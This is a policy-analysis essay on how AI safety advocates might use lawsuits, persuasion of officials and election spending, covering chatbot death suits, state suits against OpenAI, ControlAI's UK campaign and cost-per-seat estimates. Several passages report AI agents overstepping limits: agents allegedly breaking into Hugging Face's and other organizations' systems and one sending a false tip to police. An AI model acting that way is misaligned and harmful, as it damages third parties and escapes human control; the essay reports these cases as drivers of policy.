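AI safety advocates can't easily copy the legal strategy behind *Heller*, because the Constitution limits what governments do and advocates mostly want to limit companies. The strategy suits the AI industry better, since companies can argue that state AI laws violate their own rights. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department are both challenging Colorado's AI law.

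Climate advocates have sued far more often. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 cases in 62 countries, including 2,078 in the United States.

| Type of climate case | Record |
|---|---|
| Against governments, reaching a country's highest court since 2015 | 215 cases, more than half with outcomes that favor climate action |
| Over misleading claims, mostly by companies | Claimants won more than 65% of decided cases |
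| Against companies, for damages from global warming | At least 43 filed since 2015, no damages so far |
| Against companies, to make them cut emissions | No order to change behavior so far |

The results of climate cases against companies are the most relevant to AI. Claimants often win when a company has misled people, and courts have become more willing to hear other cases against companies, but no one has yet won an order restraining a company because of the damage its business does to the climate. From cases against governments in South Korea and New York State, Setzer and Higham conclude that a favorable judgment needs political will behind it to change policy.

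An industry that is losing in court can also ask legislators for protection. After dozens of cities and counties sued gun makers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocked most such suits. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would stop current climate cases against companies. A group that wins lawsuits but has no influence in Congress can therefore lose what it gained.

### Can courts produce social change on their own?

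The best-known skeptic is the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, who argues in *The Hollow Hope* (first published in 1991) that US courts rarely produce major social reform because constitutional rights are limited, judges are not fully independent of the other branches, and courts have few tools to carry out their decisions. According to Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?*, Rosenberg expects a ruling to take effect anyway if someone outside the courts rewards compliance, if someone outside the courts punishes defiance, if the market can deliver the change, or if the ruling gives cover to officials who already wanted to act.

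Rosenberg's main example is school desegregation. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By the early 1970s, about 91% did. Rosenberg credits the change mainly to Congress and the executive branch, which had begun to withhold federal money from segregated schools.

Critics reply that this standard is too demanding. In Dixon's summary, Mark Tushnet and Malcolm Feeley argue that slow or partial change still counts, and Kim Lane Scheppele asks how anyone can know what would have happened without the ruling. Michael McCann argues that lawsuits help movements by raising awareness and mobilizing supporters. Dixon adds that results depend on the remedy, and that orders with deadlines and monitoring work better.

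Rosenberg, in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, answers that he expected to find indirect effects, looked for them, and found none. He also warns that litigation takes money and people away from political organizing. But he limits his claim to suits that seek broad social reform, mostly through constitutional rights. He names product liability suits over asbestos, cars and tobacco as cases where courts had major effects. Most current suits against AI companies are closer to those than to desegregation suits.

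### Suits over deaths of chatbot users

The first widely reported case followed the death of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued in 2024, and several states then began investigating. The company restricted what minors could do on its service, agreed in January 2026 to settle a group of similar suits, and filed for bankruptcy in October. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general who warn that the restrictions on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could drop them. Settlements and voluntary changes also do not bind other companies.

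In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later and released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026.

The lawsuits don't deserve all the credit, because OpenAI also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators. But the suits created some of that pressure. Both families testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, which is the kind of indirect effect McCann describes.

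The cases have moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge grouped 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. In April, a judge in a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself refused to wait for the state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths.

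### State attorneys general

A state's attorney general can enforce consumer protection law without having suffered an injury, which removes the biggest obstacle private plaintiffs face. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Oregon followed in November (Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). All the cases were still at an early stage in late 2026. In Florida's case, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the defense had already lost an argument over which court should hear it, and a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

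The states' main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, which is the kind of claim that has done best in climate litigation. Their evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of such agents a separate count. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

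OpenAI says it has built protections for children and found nothing else comparable to the July incident. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT.

These suits could end like the states' case against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has accepted a costly rule has reason to want its rivals to face it too, so a settlement can lead a defendant to support legislation.

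Attorneys general also give AI safety advocates a way to use electoral influence without going through Congress. Voters elect them in 43 states, including all ten that have sued. Republicans hold the office in eight of the ten, so the issue has support in the party where Public First's candidates did worst. Sides and colleagues estimate that television advertising moved votes two to three times as much in attorney general races as in House races. A statewide campaign must reach many more voters than a House campaign, but an attorney general can file a suit without 60 votes in the Senate.

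### Cases brought by AI safety groups

Safety groups used the courts early on to oppose OpenAI's plan to end its founding nonprofit's control of its business. Usually only an attorney general or an insider can sue to enforce a charity's mission, so the groups had no clear way to bring their own case. Instead, Encode and a group of former OpenAI employees filed briefs in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Others wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit.

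The letters were probably more useful than the briefs. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control, citing discussions with the two attorneys general. That October, the attorneys general let a revised plan proceed on conditions, including a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. Musk's case reached a jury (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026), which rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

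In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, made a more direct attempt. They drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than damages. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July break-in and other cases in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, such as sending a false tip to Philadelphia police.

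California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can cover breaches of other laws. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may rely on that ruling, and if they succeed, other safety groups could sue in the same way. The suit also puts some safety advocates in court against Anthropic, the safety side's most prominent corporate donor.

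### Speed and cost

| Case | Began | Ended | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI (federal suit) | August 2024 | May 2026 | 1.8 | Jury rejected the claims |
| States against Meta | October 2023 | August 2026 | 2.8 | $18 billion and child-safety measures |
| States against tobacco companies | May 1994 | November 1998 | 4.5 | $206 billion and limits on marketing |
| Heller | February 2003 | June 2008 | 5.3 | Handgun ban struck down |
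| Young people's climate suit | August 2015 | March 2025 | 9.6 | Dismissed |

A federal bill can take as long as litigation, but AI changes faster than cigarettes or guns. The suits California has grouped together mainly concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced.

Litigation can be cheap for advocates. In injury cases, plaintiffs' lawyers usually pay the costs and take a share of any award, and states pay for their own suits. Even Heller was inexpensive by campaign standards. A court later ordered the city to pay the winning lawyers about $1.1 million, while outside groups spent $19.4 million supporting Alex Bores. Suing a large company can cost far more, and involvement in a case can burden advocates in other ways. In 2025, OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena Encode and other critics for their communications. Responding to subpoenas takes time and legal help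 that small nonprofits can't easily spare.

### Would liability for present harms reduce catastrophic risk?

Liability makes a company safer if a precaution costs less than the damages it would save the company. This incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion to society. A company with $500 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it $500 million in expected damages. The company would pay $300 million for the precaution but not $2 billion. If it thinks survivors would have only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the saving falls to $125 million, and it wouldn't pay $300 million either.

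The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Under current law, such awards rarely exceed nine times the actual damages. An agent that caused $10 million of damage would therefore rarely cost its developer more than about $100 million, which is little for a large AI company.

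Suits over deaths linked to chatbots have the weakest connection to catastrophic risk. A company can respond by adding parental controls and age limits without changing how it trains its next model. Suits over agents that break into computer systems are much more relevant, because better containment and monitoring would prevent both the break-ins and some of the disasters safety advocates fear. The break-ins also have victims, such as Hugging Face, that would have standing to sue.

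Deception claims could also make a company's safety promises enforceable, but they give companies a reason to promise less. Laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to publish their safety plans, make it harder for them to do so, so the lawsuits are more useful in states where advocates have already lobbied successfully for such laws. Even unsuccessful suits can make internal documents public, as the tobacco cases did on a large scale. Evidence that a company ignored a known danger could persuade officials who have no interest in the lawsuit.

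## What persuading officials and experts achieves

Some politicians support AI safeguards because somebody convinced them that the danger is real. Elite persuasion means changing what legislators, officials, company executives and scientists believe, without threatening anyone's seat. In the earlier model of deterrence, it lowers C, which is what an officeholder gives up by voting against their own view. C is zero for an officeholder who comes to agree with advocates, so advocates don't need to threaten them. Persuasion also gives lobbyists more allies.

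### Quiet and noisy politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines when firms and experts get their way without a public fight. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries, including France, Germany and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because voters paid little attention and legislators deferred to people who seemed to understand the subject. Culpepper attributes this quiet politics to that deference and the managers' lobbying capacity, and gives campaign donations little weight. When the public becomes angry, as it did about executive pay, the politics turns noisy and managers lose much of their advantage. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes the sentence "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience here means public attention to an issue, which can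 be high even when few people vote on it.

Quiet politics helps officials with specialist knowledge as well as companies. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, points out that these officials are also strongest when few people are watching, and can use their knowledge to resist business. A government body that tests AI models employs such officials.

AI became a prominent public issue in 2026. Culpepper compares corporate scandals to "earthquakes" that release built-up pressure, according to European Center for Populism Studies' *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*. That description fits the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Blavatnik School of Government's *Pepper Culpepper* explains that politicians then turn to their constituents, who mostly worry about electricity bills, jobs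 and children. This weakens both the companies' and the safety experts' private access to politicians.

Some decisions about AI are still made out of public view. In August 2026, the White House and the largest AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review advanced models, and kept the text private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Voters may force politicians to act on AI, but people with technical knowledge will still decide what a safety test has to measure.

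### Experiments on informing legislators

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their districts wanted. Many had apparently been willing to follow their constituents' opinion but hadn't known what it was.

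An AI safety group could send members of Congress similar polls on safety testing, but members would probably trust them less than polls from researchers with no stake in the result, like those in New Mexico. Answers about AI also depend heavily on wording, as the data center polls showed, so a skeptical office could easily find a poll with the opposite result.

Adam Zelizer tested the effect of policy information rather than public opinion. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators organized around one interest, in a Southern state, and met about 75 legislators to brief them on bills (Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*). *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned which legislators received research on which pending proposals. Support rose by the 60% mentioned earlier, enough to take a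 bill from, say, 15 backers in every 100 legislators to 24.

In two further experiments, briefing some legislators also changed the positions of colleagues who hadn't been briefed, even late in the process (summarized in PoliSciData's *Cue-Taking Persists Late in Policy Debates*). Legislators can't study every bill, so they copy colleagues who know the subject. Briefing one member may therefore change several votes.

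These results probably show persuasion under the most favorable conditions, because Zelizer was on the caucus's staff. Camp and colleagues found no such effect from an outside lobbyist. AI safety groups are outsiders too, and companies with far more staff will contest what the groups tell legislators.

### ControlAI in Westminster

The most thorough attempt to persuade legislators about AI risk has been in Britain. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In December 2024, it began contacting parliamentarians it had never met. About three policy advisers did most of the work, and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, became a leader of the campaign (Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The advisers briefed each politician privately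 on the risk of extinction, then asked them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls superintelligence a danger to national and global security and asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

ControlAI's campaign had gained signatures from 125 politicians by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which discloses that it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI. Of these politicians, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after one. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the others presumably signed by email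 or agreed beforehand. Each signature took only about eight working days of an adviser's time.

| Step | Who took it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Statement asking for binding regulation, to May 2026 | 93 MPs and peers | Introduced no AI law |
| Amendment on emergency shutdowns, March 2026 | 11 MPs | Offered a different clause in October |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | Opposed it |
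| Letter supporting the bill, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Repeated its opposition |

Sobel's amendment, on which ControlAI advised, would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also drafted a bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Bills like this rarely become law in Britain, because the government controls most of Parliament's time.

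The letter's signers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, had signed the earlier statement. Sitting ministers have to support government policy in public, so a campaign like this collects signatures mostly from people who have left power or never held it. Lord Goldsmith, who signed the letter, asked the government what it was discussing with other countries. The government answered that Britain would keep regulating most AI through existing regulators, at the point of use (UK Parliament (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*).

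AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Many must have been about investment or public services, but they still gave the companies hundreds of chances to describe the costs of regulation.

On October 19, 2026, the government proposed its own powers over AI companies in the same cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Smith's critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says that ministers could inspect the companies, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Detailed rules would come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. ControlAI may have made the idea more familiar, but the summer's break-ins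 are a simpler explanation for the proposal, because the government presented it as protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Parliament's interest kept growing in November. Ben Lake, an MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, published a list of gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right to examine models or power to stop dangerous development (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

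The government still did not promise a law. It wants an international agreement first, and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek one (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). A week after Burnham's remarks, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). ControlAI's signers had also asked for an international agreement, so the government adopted the part of their request that was easiest for it to accept.

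### Open letters and the White House accord

Scientists and company staff have tried to persuade governments with public statements. The table lists what they asked for alongside the binding policy that followed by early December 2026.

| Date | Request or commitment | Who made it | Binding policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders | US reporting rules, revoked in January 2025 |
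| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people | None |
| July 2026 | International work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | More than 1,100 AI company employees | None |
| September and November 2026 | Slower development and new legal controls | Dario Amodei | None |
| September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six AI companies, with President Trump | None, since the accord is voluntary |

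The Center for AI Safety organized the one-sentence 2023 statement, which made a fringe worry respectable. ControlAI's statement opens by citing it. Five months later, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain launched the first state institute for testing advanced AI. The statement deserves only part of the credit, because Britain had announced the institute's forerunner a month before the statement came out. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The British institute has survived a change of government and a change of name, and it still tests models, which suggests that officials' support for AI safety lasts longer once it is built into an institution with staff and a budget.

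The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been persuaded of the danger by 2023, when they all signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This did not slow their companies, which went on to build much stronger systems. An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still expect rivals to continue if one company stops. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

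The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asked for a specific policy, a ban on superintelligent AI, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. By September 2026, legislators in both Britain and the United States had since proposed bills for a ban (Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Neither bill had its government's support.

AI company employees who sign public letters have influence that other signers lack, because their employers need them. Protests inside OpenAI had already helped to cut Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, instead addressed the US government, which doesn't depend on the signers in the same way.

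Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a charge that is easier to make against a company's chief executive than against a scientist. One bill now before Congress would also place evaluators inside companies, but nothing shows that its backers got the idea from Amodei.

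On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Basu reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties (Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and does not commit anyone to slow down. On the same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more independent.

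Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to a run of alarming safety failures. With the midterms five weeks away, Trump also had an electoral reason to show he was acting. Persuasion may have shaped some of the accord's terms, since safety advocates had been asking for outside audits for years. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. If the companies follow through, advocates will have gained a practice that Congress could later make compulsory.

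The accord could also make a law less likely, because a senator who would rather not vote on AI can now cite it as a reason not to. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

### Do the conversions last?

A skeptic can object that politicians give this kind of support because they lose nothing by it, and withdraw it when somebody powerful objects. The British record fits this well. A Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement was asking the government to keep a promise in the party's 2024 manifesto. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough 2026), notes that the government had still introduced no such law by October 2026. By then ministers had seen a drawback to legislating, because Britain depends on foreign models. Research that Smith cites found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model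 releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has stricter rules.

Politicians who have been persuaded can also lose their seats. lgonza compares ControlAI with the Conservative Environment Network, which had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. One party's defeat would hurt ControlAI less, since its supporters come from all the main parties.

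Another of lgonza's comparisons suggests that ControlAI lacks large public support. In 2005, Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a British climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it. The government proposed a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. About 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations had joined the campaign. ControlAI's supporters had sent about 10,000 emails by May 2026, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. The climate campaign also concerned a problem that most voters already accepted as real.

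The argument for persuasion is that a law needs sponsors who understand the subject well enough to write the bill, answer hostile questions and notice when a compromise would make it ineffective. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener did this in New York and California, and both states now have AI safety laws. Threats and advertisements can win a vote on such a bill but can't produce a legislator able to write it. In Zelizer's experiments, other legislators followed a well-informed colleague. ControlAI's harder request in September also went better than skeptics would predict, with more than 70 MPs and peers supporting an outright ban after the government had rejected it.

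Sponsors matter most just after a scandal, when politicians want to act and have little time to work out how. A group that has already briefed them has a proposal ready, while one that starts then has to compete with company lobbyists for a meeting. But sponsors rarely defeat a determined government by themselves.

Persuading a legislator may achieve more in Washington than in Westminster. A member of Congress can draft a bill, amend it in committee and bargain over a vote without the president's permission, and party leaders have less control over members than they do in Britain. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed across all its countries by March 2026. For the bills that Congress will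 consider in 2027, the few members on the relevant committees, especially the Republicans, matter far more than the total number briefed.

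## An estimate of electoral leverage beside the alternatives

Donors choosing whether to fund an election campaign, a lobbyist, a lawsuit or a briefing need to know what each achieves for the money, but published estimates cover only the cost of raising one candidate's chance of winning one primary. These estimates come from supporters of Alex Bores who wanted to know whether a gift to his campaign did more good than a gift to an AI safety charity.

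### What it cost to help Alex Bores

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), Eric Neyman, who organized a working group to rank political donations, estimated that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost $85,000. The estimate starts with the chance of a narrow loss. In Neyman's simulations, Bores lost by less than one point about 1.45% of the time. With 90,000 voters, that means roughly a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, so 1,000 extra votes would raise his chance of winning by about 1.6 points.

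Neyman then assumed that a vote costs $100 in a typical primary, based partly on experts' casual remarks, and tripled it for New York. At $300 a vote, 1,000 votes cost $300,000, or about $190,000 per point. Neyman divided this by 2.5 for gifts on launch day, because early money also attracts endorsements, and by 2 for the rest of 2025. Finally, Neyman raised the price by about a tenth because a well-funded Bores might provoke the industry's super PAC to spend more.

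By April 2026, Neyman thought that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes, down from an earlier estimate of 12, and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, 2026). Outside groups had spent far more than expected, so each extra advertisement did less. The last fundraising report before the primary had also passed, so new donations could no longer make the campaign look strong.

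| Estimate | Date of gift | Net votes for $3,500 | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | Launch day, October 2025 | about 12 | $85,000 |
| Neyman | Rest of 2025 | about 12 | $105,000 |
| Neyman | April 2026 | about 5 | a little under $350,000 |
| Smith | June 2026 | about 4 | about $219,000 |

The last row combines two of Smith's guesses, four votes for $3,500 and one point for every 250 votes. Smith's cost per point is lower than Neyman's April figure because Smith expected a closer race, in which each vote matters more.

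In *Epistemic spot check* (2025), Michael Dickens accepted the October model's structure but rebuilt it with ranges in place of most single numbers. In a 15-minute search for research on the cost of a vote, Dickens found one estimate of $145, from elections between 1990 and 2000, and a mail experiment that implied implausibly cheap votes. Dickens therefore gave the cost per vote a very wide range, with the 75th percentile ten times the 25th.

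The result was a 50% chance that the true price was between $36,000 and $380,000 per point, compared with about $49,000 to $210,000 on Neyman's figures. The cost per vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. The bonus for early money and the discount for the industry's response were the next largest, and Dickens called both "completely made up".

Bores lost by 4,303 votes, so no ordinary donation changed the outcome. That is consistent with the estimate, since even under the model an extra 1,000 votes would change the outcome less than 2% of the time. The race was closer than expected under the model. A simpler version, which treats every winning margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, would put only 13% of races within the actual four points. At the April price of $700 a vote, closing the gap would have cost about $3 million more, assuming the price held and Bores's opponents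 did not respond.

Two of Neyman's inputs were too low. About 108,000 people voted, a fifth more than Neyman assumed. Neyman also allowed for about $2 million in spending by the industry's super PAC if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race. The super PAC spent $8.15 million, though mostly for reasons other than that fundraising. The election result provides almost no evidence about the most important input, the cost of a vote, because outside groups spent nearly equal amounts for and against Bores.

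### How many seats a network could gain

No published estimate covers a network's whole list of candidates, so the calculation below is original, and readers can substitute their own numbers. It converts the earlier estimates for endorsements and television into seats, using the same primary with 80,000 voters and general election with 300,000.

A change in the margin affects who wins only if the race is close. This estimate assumes that, before the network gets involved, a contested primary is equally likely to end anywhere between a 15-point loss and a 15-point win. Each added point of margin then raises the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points. For a competitive general election, the assumed range is ten points either way, so each added point raises the chance by five percentage points.

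| What the network does in each race | Change in margin | Added chance of winning | Seats from 17 races | Cost per expected seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, endorsement only | 0.33 points | 1.1 points | 0.2 | very low |
| General, endorsement only | 0.03 points | 0.2 points | 0.03 | very low |
| Primary, $400,000 of television, weak effect | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.3 | $24 million |
| Primary, $400,000 of television, middle effect | 2 points | 6.7 points | 1.1 | $6 million |
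| Primary, $400,000 of television, strong effect | 4 points | 13.3 points | 2.3 | $3 million |
| General, $400,000 of television, weak effect | 0.25 points | 1.3 points | 0.2 | $32 million |
| General, $400,000 of television, middle effect | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.4 | $16 million |

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and by late October its super PACs had spent an average of about $500,000 per candidate, excluding Bores. In a realistic mix of races, this support would raise each candidate's chance of winning by an average of 2 to 10 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.3 to 1.7 of the 435 House seats. By comparison, Gage reports that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November.

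Neyman's launch-day price works out at $8.5 million per expected seat, and Dickens's range at $3.6 million to $38 million. These are close to the figures in the table, but the agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all of the estimates depend on similar guesses about the cost of a vote. None of the prices would hold for very large sums spent on a single race.

The range of 0.3 to 1.7 seats is probably somewhat generous. If contested primaries can end anywhere within 30 points either way, as in Neyman's simpler model, the gains in the primary rows fall by half. If the average nominee then has an 80% chance of winning in November, a network that worked only in primaries would gain 0.3 to 1.4 seats.

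### What a seat is worth

Winning a seat adds a full vote only if the rival would have voted the other way. In the races Public First entered, the rival would often have agreed, as Lasher did with Bores. Electing a Republican who favors safeguards may add nothing if the Democrat in the race favors them too. An average of 0.3 votes per seat seems reasonable, with 0.1 and 0.5 as the low and high cases.

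One member's vote then has to decide whether a bill passes. If the number of House members who support a bill is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 that includes the 218 needed, one vote decides the outcome 1% of the time. That estimate is high for the next Congress. Democrats will hold at least 258 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so a bill that unites them passes with at least 40 votes to spare. One seat matters mainly on bills that divide them, such as a deal on preemption.

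The Senate has fewer members than the House, so each vote is more likely to be decisive. With 56 Democrats, support for a safety bill might be equally likely to fall anywhere from 53 to 67 votes. One senator would then decide the outcome about 7% of the time. By this measure, one more senator is worth about seven more House members.

Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto any federal bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 32 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AI safety advocates could not plausibly gain close to that many seats.

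A committed sponsor could be worth much more than a vote. Neyman described three things Bores might do in the House: steer some money toward AI safety in a large spending bill, improve AI legislation written by others, and sponsor a major law once the politics allowed it. Neyman also counted the chance that Bores would later hold higher office, and noted that representatives who raise more money tend to get better committee seats. A vote on a committee of about 50 members counts for roughly nine times as much as a vote on the House floor.

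This estimate assumes that a quarter of the members a network elects become committed sponsors, and that each sponsor raises the chance of one useful AI safety provision becoming law by three points over a two-year Congress. A network that gains 0.85 seats, which is what 5 points per candidate would produce, then raises that chance by about 0.6 points. The same seats add 0.26 of a vote, which raises the chance of the House passing a close bill by about 0.26 points, and the Senate or the president could still block the bill. Expertise and commitment therefore probably account for more than half of the electoral gain from selection.

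### Deterrence and the total

The number of sitting members who change their behavior is much harder to estimate. The crypto industry's market bill gained only seven House Democrats after Fairshake's victories in 2024. Even if fear of Fairshake explains all seven, seven is a sensible upper limit for a safety network with a smaller reputation. White found that Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races in 2026, so such a threat may not last beyond one election.

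The effect could also be negative. If three Republicans who might have supported safety tests conclude from November's results that the issue belongs to Democrats, the network loses three votes.

Part of the safety side's deterrent effect would be to counteract the industry's threats. If a few members had kept quiet because of the attacks on Bores and stopped worrying when he nearly won, the safety side would have gained a few votes, but nobody knows whether such members exist.

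| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of winning, per candidate | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| House seats gained from 17 candidates | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Votes per seat gained | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Votes from selection | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Votes from deterrence | −3 | 1 | 7 |
| Total House votes | −3.0 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Change in the chance that the House passes a close bill | −3.0 points | 1.3 points | 7.9 points |

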